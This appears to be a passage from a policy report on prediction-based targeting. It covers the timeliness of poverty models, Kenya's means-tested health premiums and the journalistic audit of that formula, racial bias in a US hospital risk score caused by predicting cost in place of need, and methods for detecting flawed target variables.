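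Whether phone records or surveys are the better choice depends on the budget per household screened. If a programme has only $4 for each household in the country, a $1.25 survey uses almost a third of it. Assuming surveys cost $4 per household, Aiken and colleagues find that phone records are better below a budget of $15 per household using the accuracy measured in Bangladesh, and below $51 using the accuracy measured in Togo. Of 95 countries, 10 have social assistance budgets below $15 per household and another 19 have budgets between $15 and $51. This is the basis for the claim that phone records would be best in 10 to 30 percent of countries.

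The lower end of that range is better supported, because the upper end relies on the Togo data, which leave out households without matched phone records. The calculation also assumes a single round of payments, though a government can spread the cost of one survey over several years. It doesn't account for people manipulating their phone use, which the Nairobi experiment showed is possible. It also omits two disadvantages of surveys, which take up families' time and become less accurate as they age.

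### When a model needs updating

A poverty model can go out of date in two ways. The relationship between traits and consumption can change, for example when motorbikes become so cheap that owning one no longer suggests a family is comfortable. A family's record can also become outdated because the family has had two more children or sold its motorbike since the last visit. Updating the records costs much more than refitting the model, because it means revisiting everyone in the registry rather than surveying a few thousand households.

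Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, separated the two effects using repeated surveys of the same households over ten years in four African countries. They could fit a formula on one round, apply it to traits recorded in another, and check the predictions against consumption in a later one. With a current formula and current traits, the error rate averaged 42.4 percent. It rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update, more slowly than in the nine-country audit's simulated delays. Programmes typically wait five to eight years between updates, by which time the error rate would reach roughly 51 to 56 percent.

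Outdated household records harmed targeting about three times as much as an outdated formula. A ministry that refits its formula every year but doesn't update its registry is therefore fixing the smaller problem. Aiken and colleagues weighed survey costs against misdirected benefits and recommend that most programmes update both the records and the formula every one to three years.

New phone records cost almost nothing, but refitting the model still requires a survey. In Togo, using a model or phone records from about two years earlier lowered the share of poor people found by 5 to 7 percentage points. That loss offset most of the phone model's 8-point lead over choosing the poorest prefectures. Old phone records also miss some people entirely, since 21 percent of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

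Updating does not help much in a sudden crisis, when consumption falls faster than traits such as housing change, as in the Lima simulation. According to the World Bank's data blog, more sophisticated algorithms fail in similar ways because their inputs lack the necessary information. Ranking by neighbours may do better over time. Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020) found in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso was initially 14 percent more accurate than community ranking, but that community ranking was later more accurate.

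### A better predictor or more places

A ministry could also leave its model as it is and help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these two uses of money. Their planner wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can select a share α. The value V of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it selects, or 1 minus the exclusion error. If welfare and prediction errors are both normally distributed,

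V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cutoff on the normal curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below the cutoffs for both predicted and actual welfare, when the correlation between predicted and actual welfare is √R².

Suppose the planner wants to find the worst-off 20 percent, has places for 20 percent, and has a model with an R-squared of 0.25. The formula gives these results:

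| | Share of the worst-off found | Share of those selected who are not among the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 44% | 56% |
| Places for 40% instead of 20% | 69% | 66% |
| R-squared of 0.45 instead of 0.25 | 54% | 46% |

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues divide the gain from more places by the gain from better prediction and call the result the prediction-access ratio. Here the ratio is about 25 points divided by 11, or 2.4. The planner should add places unless doing so costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

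For small, equal steps, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R-squared is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3 to 50 percent of the population, and there are no more places than people in that group. Most real programmes meet these conditions. When places are very scarce, the ratio becomes large, because even a perfect model can't select more people than there are places.

Better prediction is the more valuable improvement when the model explains almost none of the variation and when it explains nearly all of it. The quality of a ranking depends on the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is the square root of R-squared, so raising R-squared from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1. When the model is nearly perfect and the number of places equals the size of the target group, the remaining mistakes are all close to the cutoff, and a small improvement removes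 many of them.

The pattern held up in German records of 274,515 jobseekers, even though the data are not normally distributed. A complex model predicting how long each person would stay unemployed had an R-squared of only 0.15. To find three quarters of the high-risk jobseekers, an employment office would have to screen a share of all jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the high-risk group's share. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer high-risk jobseekers than the complex model.

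The weakest assumption for cash aid is that selecting the wrong person does no harm. This is plausible when a caseworker interviews the people selected and can send home anyone who doesn't need help. But each extra cash recipient either adds to the programme's cost or reduces the other payments. With twice as many places in the example, the programme reached many more of the worst-off, but two thirds of the recipients were then outside the target group.

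Using the correlations measured in Bangladesh, the formula predicts that phone records would identify 31 percent of the poorest households and the proxy means test 54 percent, close to the actual 32 and 52 percent. To identify as many as the proxy means test did, a phone-based programme would have to pay about 40 percent of all households instead of 21 percent. On a fixed budget, that would cut each payment nearly in half.

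Comparing 1 percentage point of capacity with 0.01 of R-squared is also somewhat arbitrary, since nobody buys either in those units. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues deliberately leave costs for the planner to fill in, and when they make capacity four times as expensive, improving prediction is the better choice over a wider range. They also assume that a better model shrinks all errors equally, although real improvements may help only some groups. Their formula gives everyone a score, but a woman in rural Togo who has no phone isn't in the ranking, so moving the cutoff further up to add places doesn't help her.

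*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) calls these models stylized and cites mixed evidence on how much it helps to target individuals. Early warning systems in Wisconsin schools can deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk, but outreach to prevent evictions works substantially better when it targets individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

A planner can also change how predictions become payments. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) adjusts each household's estimated shortfall for the precision of the estimate and the distribution of incomes before dividing the budget. This requires no new data or model. In its simulations, least squares and a machine-learning method predicted consumption about equally well, but they performed very differently when a simple rule set payments as if their predictions were correct.

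## Kenya: health premiums set by predicted income

The Kenyan government uses a proxy means test to decide how much families must pay for public health insurance, rather than how much they receive in benefits. In October 2024 a new agency, the Social Health Authority, took over the insurance from the National Hospital Insurance Fund. The old fund deducted contributions from salaries, and informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings (about $4) a month. Now every household must register and pay 2.75 percent of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. Employers still deduct the money from salaries, but 83 percent of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records, according to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). The Authority asks their households about toilets, roofs, radios and schooling, and uses a regression to estimate their income from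 the answers.

Kenya uses an ordinary regression for an unusual purpose, setting health premiums for households without salaries. The regression predicts the logarithm of consumption per head from 43 variables, with separate weights for urban and rural households, and statisticians fitted it to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The *Social Health Insurance Act* (2023) describes means testing as a way to determine whether a household "has the ability to pay" its premium, which is a yes-or-no question. Kenya had already used proxy means tests for a question like that. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) describes a programme launched in 2020–21 in which some counties used one to choose poor households for free insurance. But the regulations quoted in Nation's *Kenyan households to pay 2.75pc to new Social Health Insurance Fund* charge households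 without salaries 2.75 percent of their income "as determined by the means testing instrument".

### When a score becomes a bill

Suppose the ministry charges every household in the invented village from the start of this report a fixed percentage of its predicted consumption, instead of using the predictions to choose four households for aid.

| Household | True consumption ($) | Predicted consumption ($) | Decision about aid | Error in the bill |
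|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | correct | +33% |
| B | 15 | 25 | wrong | +67% |
| C | 18 | 18 | correct | none |
| D | 19 | 21 | correct | +11% |
| E | 24 | 19 | wrong | −21% |
| F | 27 | 24 | correct | −11% |
| G | 31 | 30 | correct | −3% |
| H | 38 | 33 | correct | −13% |
| I | 45 | 37 | correct | −18% |
| J | 60 | 42 | correct | −30% |

The same predictions put two households in the wrong group and result in the wrong premium for nine. Three of the four poor households pay too much, and all six of the others pay too little.

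The pull of least squares towards the average does little harm when a programme only ranks families, but it makes the amounts on their bills wrong. Since the Kenyan formula predicts a logarithm, its errors also multiply the bill. If y is the logarithm of a household's true consumption and ŷ the prediction, then before any minimum

bill charged / correct bill = exp(ŷ − y)

An overestimate of 0.5 therefore raises the bill by 65 percent.

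Some of these mistakes don't change what a family pays, because the minimum premium is 300 shillings a month. That is 2.75 percent of about 10,900 shillings, so a family whose true and predicted monthly incomes are both below that level owes the minimum whatever the error. But a family with 5,000 shillings a month owes 6 percent of its income even if the prediction is perfect.

The premium is a share of income, but the formula predicts consumption. This substitution matters little when choosing whom to help, but when setting premiums it may require a family living on savings or money from relatives to pay a percentage of income it never earned.

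### Rebuilding a formula without its weights

The government published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but it was too general for anyone to calculate a premium from it. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, filed an information request for the exact formula, variables and weights. The Authority did not respond until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it sent a ten-page document that named the survey, the variables and the type of regression, but left out the weights.

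Lighthouse Reports, another investigative newsroom, worked with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian to reconstruct the weights. Least squares normally has a single best solution, so anyone who runs the same regression on the same survey should get the same weights. The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau and matched the 43 variables to its questions. They fitted the urban and rural formulas on 80 percent of the households and tested them on the remaining 20 percent. Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

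The copy could still differ from the original, because the Authority might have cleaned the data differently, filled in missing answers or adjusted the predictions afterwards. The reporters found that their formulas fitted about as well as those in a working paper by at least one researcher who had helped develop the system, which is some indirect evidence that the copy is accurate. Comparing its results with a few hundred real bills would be a much stronger check.

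Real errors could easily be larger than those in the reporters' test. Families who register with the Authority fill in the form themselves and may misreport what they own, although the Authority says it takes answers from government databases where it can. The reporters also fitted and tested the formula on data from the same year, so their figures don't account for any drift since 2021.

### How the errors fall

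The rebuilt formula had an R-squared of 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones, which is normal for a proxy means test. Even a normal fit implies large errors for the poorest families, by the algebra set out for the nine African countries. A rural family that consumes 37 percent of the typical amount is one unit below the average on the logarithmic scale. The formula will on average place it only 0.46 units below, so its premium before the minimum is applied will typically be about 70 percent too high. An urban family in the same position will typically be charged about 40 percent too much before the minimum.

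The formula overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households in the test and estimated it correctly for 16 percent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. Because of the minimum premium, not all of the poorest households with overestimated consumption would have been overcharged.

The survey included an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who sometimes skipped meals. The formula would charge them more than two and a half times the right amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had completed a year of vocational school. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes a hypothetical family with an income of 11,000 shillings and a predicted income of 18,500, which raises their monthly premium from about 300 shillings to 510. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings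 to the predicted income, which adds about 80 shillings to the monthly premium.

The reporters also measured exclusion error, and their results look much worse than those in the abstract of a paper by two Kenyan researchers, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*. The two researchers had designed a proxy means test to choose households for subsidies and to estimate what informal households could pay.

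| Households to be found | Lottery for the same number of places | Lighthouse Reports | *Social protection in Kenya* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40% | 60% | 39% | 25.9% |
| Poorest 25% | 75% | more than 50% | 2.7% |

The two formulas differed, and the paper may have used more generous cutoffs. Even so, a formula of this kind seems unlikely to miss only 2.7 percent of the poorest quarter unless it selects far more people than that quarter contains. The paper's catalogue entry now carries a notice that the publisher withdrew the paper in May 2026 at the authors' request.

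Lighthouse Reports says the exclusion error rises as households become poorer, but it used a lower cutoff for each poorer group. The second row counts families in the poorest quarter whom the formula placed above the 25th percentile, and a smaller group is harder to identify exactly. The figures do not mean that a very poor family is more likely than a fairly poor one to be placed above the same cutoff.

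Poor households were also more likely to be misclassified if they had electricity, lived in a richer county, consisted mostly of women or had a head who had finished secondary school. Such households are less often poor, and the formula relies on that average difference, so it tends to overestimate the incomes of those that are poor. When the score sets a price, poor families are in effect charged more for having schooling or electricity.

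The Kenyan formula isn't unusually bad, since its 39 percent is close to the 36 percent average that Brown and colleagues found for a similar poverty line. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the audit didn't compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums, so the audit can't show that a flat fee or a tax would treat poor families better.

### What the government knew before the launch

The Authority had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the system. According to The Elephant, which published the investigation's main article, IDinsight reported shortly before the launch that the formula was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest places, and it predated several economic shocks. The consultants wrote that, without new data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate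 means and the corresponding contributions".

Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, published another warning a month before the launch, in World Health Expo's *Is proxy means testing ideal for Kenya's healthcare landscape?* (2024). He expected the test to misclassify poor families and called for a robust appeals process. An anonymous source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the formula would handle irregular earnings poorly. Another described resistance inside the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place". The anonymous accounts are hard to check, but the consultants' written report is enough to show that the government had been warned of the problem.

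IDinsight could not get new national data in time, so it proposed ways to improve the income predictions. One model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models would place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some predictions. For example, any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

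The consultants reported "a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households" but did not guarantee that the model would improve overall. When Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the repaired system, it put 47 percent of households in the correct band, down from 54 percent under the original regression, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households.

Both results could be right. IDinsight used its own new survey, while the reporters tested the repairs on the 2021 survey, and a change that suits conditions in 2024 may look like a mistake in older data. But IDinsight's survey was not nationally representative, so a 7 percent gain on it was weak evidence for a system meant for the whole country. IDinsight also said it could give no figures for accuracy. The reporters' result is less surprising, because sorting households into bands discards information, much as the yes-or-no target did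 in the nine-country audit.

It is also unclear whether anyone implemented the fixes. IDinsight reported that it delivered the code to the health ministry by the end of September 2024, but the formula that the Authority disclosed in November 2025 was the original regression. The consultants told the reporters that they had supplied recommendations and data, and that continuing to improve the model was outside their contract.

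### Leaving the errors to appeals

David Khaoya, who co-wrote the withdrawn paper, worked on the early design while working for a consultancy that advised the ministry. He told the reporters that the designers had to choose which mistakes to tolerate. They could identify poor families correctly and undercharge many rich ones, or identify rich families correctly and overcharge more of the poor. The government chose the second option. He argued that a rich family billed too little will never ask to pay more, whereas a poor family billed too much can appeal.

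The first half of that argument is sound. Undercharging also costs more money per mistake than overcharging, since a wealthy household may pay thousands of shillings too little, while a poor household may pay hundreds too much. It is less clear how the choice entered the formula, because ordinary least squares penalizes both kinds of error equally. Perhaps it entered through later adjustments, or through a decision to accept the errors as they were.

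The second half depends on whether poor people appeal, and whether appealing works. A family billed 650 shillings a month instead of 300 is overcharged 4,200 shillings a year, so it has good reason to appeal. But it must first know the bill is wrong, and the Authority has not disclosed the weights. In the earlier free insurance programme, many poor households did not know they were enrolled.

People also tend to learn what they owe when they are ill. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, registered only after she broke her leg. The hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings, a full year's premium, before an operation. Her friends raised less than half of it. She went home and had the operation a week later, but could not afford further premiums or aftercare. A month-long appeal would have come too late to help her. Florence Atieno did appeal, through an automated line, because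 she was struggling to pay while pregnant. Lighthouse Reports says the system turned her down without giving a reason. Two cases are too few to show how often appeals fail, but they illustrate two obstacles, the urgency of treatment and refusals without explanation.

Appeals work well for correcting wrong answers on the form, but most of these errors occur even when the answers are accurate. The couple in Murang'a do own a radio, so an official who checked their form would find it accurate and confirm the bill. To correct the bill, the official would have to measure the couple's actual income, which the government adopted a proxy to avoid doing.

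Many families may respond to a high bill by not paying. *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (allAfrica, 2026), a guide by the fact-checking organization Africa Check, cites the Authority's figures for March 2026, which show 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors in all. If every formal member was paying, about 5 percent of the informal members were. Citizen Digital's *CS Duale says 26 million Kenyans enrolled on SHA* reports an earlier count of 890,000 informal contributors, which would be about 7 percent of the 12.6 million.

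Overcharging can't explain all of the nonpayment, since few informal workers paid into the old fund either, and healthy people often put off buying insurance. But a low number of appeals would not show that the bills were right, because overcharged people who decide not to pay have little reason to appeal, and undercharged people gain from the mistake. A designer who relies on complaints will hear mostly from people who are overcharged but still paying.

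The government could instead use official records to identify rich families, as Chile does. It could then lower its income estimates for poor families without waiting for rich families to report their wealth.

### The Authority's defence

The Authority did not answer the reporters' questions before publication, but it issued a statement on 6 May 2026. According to Nairobi Leo, the statement began by saying that under the old fund, someone earning a million shillings a month paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent, while an informal worker earning 10,000 paid 500, or 5 percent. The Authority said that a uniform rate of 2.75 percent corrects this and that 54 percent of salaried contributors now pay less.

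That criticism of flat fees is fair. The new rate is more equal for salaried workers, whose incomes are known. For an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings, it is an improvement only if the predicted income is about right. The correct premium would be 300 shillings, or 3 percent of income, but a bill of 650 shillings would take 6.5 percent, more than under the old system.

The Authority called proxy means testing "a globally recognized best practice" and cited Colombia and Indonesia. Both are precedents for deciding who gets help, but they provide little evidence on whether the same kind of score can set a price.

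The Authority's main evidence was the distribution of bills. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that 45 percent of informal households were assessed at 300 to 500 shillings a month and 47 percent at 501 to 850. Another 7.1 percent were assessed at 1,001 to 3,499 shillings, and 0.4 percent at more than that. The Authority concluded that the system mostly places households in low bands.

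These figures show what families owe but not what they earn. A family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 650 still counts among the 92 percent billed 850 or less. More than half of the households were assessed at more than the old flat fee of 500 shillings.

The Authority added that it charges the lowest rate in each band and uses the lower estimate for each household, to protect people from overestimates. This would be a sensible correction, and the reporters' reconstruction did not include it, but it is hard to reconcile with the amounts charged. If the Authority billed this way using the published bands, the average premium would be about 460 shillings. The health minister gave an average of 660 in October 2025 (Capital FM, *SHIF collections hit Sh79.2bn, Health CS Duale*). The Authority may use narrower bands, or may have changed its method since then.

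The Authority said that in designing the system it had consulted universities, government bodies and development partners, used nationally representative data and incorporated outside experts' advice. According to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), it also said that some of the questions the journalists highlighted "were for future modelling and do not impact current premiums". If so, the list of variables it had disclosed under the Ombudsman's order did not accurately describe the formula in use. Publishing the weights would show which variables affect current premiums.

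The government pays the whole premium for households that its social protection department identifies as indigent, which the minister said covered 2.2 million people in October 2025. Others can pay in instalments of as little as 10 shillings a day. By then, 323,629 of the 7.3 million members the Authority had assessed were doing so. Instalments help families with irregular incomes, but they don't reduce an excessive premium. The Authority also promised clearer decisions, quicker reviews, assisted and digital channels for appeals, and mediation of disputes. According to Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, it will keep refining the tool as households register. New registrations will update the household records, but updating the weights requires a new consumption survey.

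In July 2026 President William Ruto abandoned a means-tested scheme for university funding, saying that it had nearly closed most universities. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator urged him to reconsider the health scheme too. The government has kept the health scheme. Officials, including the deputy president in The Standard's *Kindiki*, have at times promised a new, more accurate means-testing tool. In November 2026 Africa Check still described premiums as 2.75 percent of income estimated from a questionnaire about housing, services and household members.

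## United States hospitals: medical cost in place of medical need

Kenya's premiums went wrong largely because the formula predicted consumption badly. A risk score used in American hospitals predicted its target variable well but still gave priority to the wrong patients.

Many hospitals run care management programmes for people with complicated illnesses, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most, and assume that those patients will also benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, which Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. It used a year of insurance claims, including age,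 sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

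| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, as a percentile | 52 | 50 |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An ordinary accuracy check compares predictions with the target variable, which here was cost. The score passed this check because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs. The fault appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

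Cost understated Black patients' medical need because hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The overall averages didn't show the lower spending because Black patients were sicker and so cost more in total, $8,442 against $7,540.

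A more accurate cost model would not have helped. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,500 to a patient's yearly cost, and Black patients cost $1,800 less at any given level of health. If H is the number of illnesses and C the cost, then

White patients: C = 2,500H

Black patients: C = 2,500H − 1,800

A perfect cost model gives a white patient with 4 illnesses a score of $10,000. A Black patient needs 4.72 illnesses on average to get the same score, because spending is $1,800 lower for Black patients at the same level of illness and rises by $2,500 with each additional illness (1,800/2,500 = 0.72). This gap depends only on how spending relates to illness, so predicting cost more accurately would not shrink it. The error consistently lowers the target for one group, unlike random mistakes in a consumption survey, which make the ranking of all households less accurate.

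### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

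| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

For a programme meant to prevent emergencies, avoidable cost was a better target than total cost. The model trained to predict avoidable cost found more of the avoidable costs and more of the illness. It did worse only on total cost, which these programmes do not generally reduce. Choosing between avoidable cost and chronic conditions is harder, because each model was best at finding its own target. The hospital would have to decide whether the programme is mainly meant to prevent emergencies or to care for the sickest people.

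The study's best-known figure is more dramatic and comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This probably overstates what a better target could achieve, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health, which is not known in advance. The swaps also brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cutoff must have been sicker than some above it.

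Adding inputs is not a safe substitute for changing the target. A record of specialist visits, for example, predicts future cost partly because it reflects who can get to a specialist. Including it could improve the cost prediction while worsening the choice of patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the hospital case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is biased.

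### What companies, hospitals and regulators did next

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

UnitedHealth said that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the problem was that it predicted cost rather than medical need. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also use other information, especially the doctor's expertise. But the doctors in the study had corrected very little of the racial disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent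 were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it. STAT (2020), a health news outlet, found the problem in several other algorithms at hospitals across the country. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested its own risk scores against the study's definition of bias.

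In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those used them to find high-risk outpatients (University of Minnesota School of Public Health). Only 61 percent of the hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy, and 44 percent had tested them for bias (Tradeoffs, 2025). Even these tests might not have caught the fault of using cost in place of need, because the score predicted cost accurately, and a bias test that compared predicted with actual cost for each race would have found almost no bias.

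Federal rules have a similar gap. A 2024 regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate through their use of these tools. It also requires them to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The hospital score's fault was in its target, but this second duty depends on a tool's inputs and would cover the score only because the score happened to use age and sex.

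Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, although the American College of Radiology reported that the government's enforcement plans had become unclear. A court later struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those the court voided, and the Department of Health and Human Services says it will keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

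Since January 2025, certified medical record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists its intended use, training data and validation among them. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), a rule finalized in October 2026 ends this disclosure requirement as part of a package that the government expects to save $1.55 billion. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect from late December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The disclosures gave hospitals a starting point for asking what a score was trained to predict, though they would not have exposed a bad target on their own.

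### How data scientists arrive at a target

A careful team could easily end up predicting cost. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who weighed a target's validity against its accuracy and convenience, and cost does well on accuracy and convenience but not on validity. It is a single number that every insurer already records, and past cost helps to predict future cost. There was also precedent, since the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

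When a candidate target failed on one of these criteria, the interviewees usually adjusted it or found another. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow a target from earlier projects | A college grade average above 3.0 | Earlier teams may have chosen badly |
| Swap one target for another | Kidney function in place of heart disease, as a complication of diabetes | The new target may be easier to predict for the wrong reason |
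| Combine several measures | School grades compared with the grades that test scores predict, as "work ethic" | The gap can have other causes |
| Predict a cheap measure and check it against a trusted one | Performance in an early online lesson, checked against reading tests | The trusted measure may cover few people |
| Refine the definition | Diabetes in pets, redefined with vets 20 to 30 times | Some cases remain mislabelled |

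The diabetes project shows how the search for accuracy can distort the choice of target. The data scientist switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict and kidney function was easier. But the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new target, so part of the prediction was almost circular. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said the circularity would matter more in a clinic.

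Combining measures can capture more of a goal, but it can also produce a residual labeled as a trait it may not measure. In the "work ethic" model, a student whose test scores predicted a grade average of 3.4 but who earned 2.9 would score −0.5. That student may be lazy, or may have a night job or a sick parent. The data scientist later noticed that students with low work ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also matched who stayed in college and graduated. This is some evidence for the measure, although a night job could also make a student copy homework or drop out.

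The check against reading tests most resembles a proxy means test. The team used test scores, available from only a small fraction of schools, as a reference measure to check a cheaper proxy available for everyone. The parallel is imperfect because the schools that shared scores may not have been typical.

One interviewee abandoned a project that had looked successful. The model accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests, but doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. Its accuracy for those patients was therefore weak evidence of how well it would screen general patients. Similarly, the audit of phone owners in Togo provided little evidence about people without phones.

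The interviewees also questioned targets before training a model. One pointed out that a patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff, not because the patient was very ill. Someone who asked early enough what besides illness affects medical cost would soon find unequal access to care. These accounts come from a small group recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so they show how people choose targets but not how often they choose badly.

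### Finding a wrong target without observing the goal

Nobody can record medical need directly, but a designer can train models on several plausible targets and compare whom each one selects. If they select mostly the same people, the choice of target matters little. In the hospital data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high under the chronic illness model as under the cost model, so the choice needed justification. This comparison can be made with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same three targets and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one.

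Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can share the same flaw. A hospital's count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed illnesses, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are by that count, as they do by medical cost. The real gap between Black and white patients may therefore have been larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 illnesses for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients.

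Another check compares groups at equal scores. If R is the score and H is some measure of health other than the target, a fair score should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

which means that Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill on average. It helps to run the comparison twice, once with H and once with the target. If the groups match on cost but differ on health, the target is at fault. If they differ on cost as well, the model is also predicting its target badly for one of them. The comparison can find only differences between groups that someone has recorded and thought to compare, such as the Kenyan households with and without electricity.

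Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a model predicts something it should not. The designer names one or more acceptable proxies for the goal and a forbidden outcome, such as an applicant's race, or anxiety when the tool is supposed to diagnose depression. Some correlation with the forbidden outcome is no proof of a fault, since depressed people are often anxious. The test asks whether the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as an acceptable one. With L as the average prediction error, the hypotheses are

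H₀: L(forbidden) ≤ L(acceptable), for at least one acceptable proxy

H₁: L(forbidden) > L(acceptable), for every acceptable proxy

With several acceptable proxies, the procedure is as follows.

1. On one part of the data, fit a separate curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This step is called calibration.
2. On another part, calculate the error of each probability for each person.
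3. Rank each person's errors from smallest to largest, and average the rank of the forbidden outcome over everyone.
4. Shuffle the outcome labels within each person many times. If the shuffled average is rarely as high as the real one, the model passes.

A pass is evidence that the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply be too small.

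Coston applied the test to a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of people.

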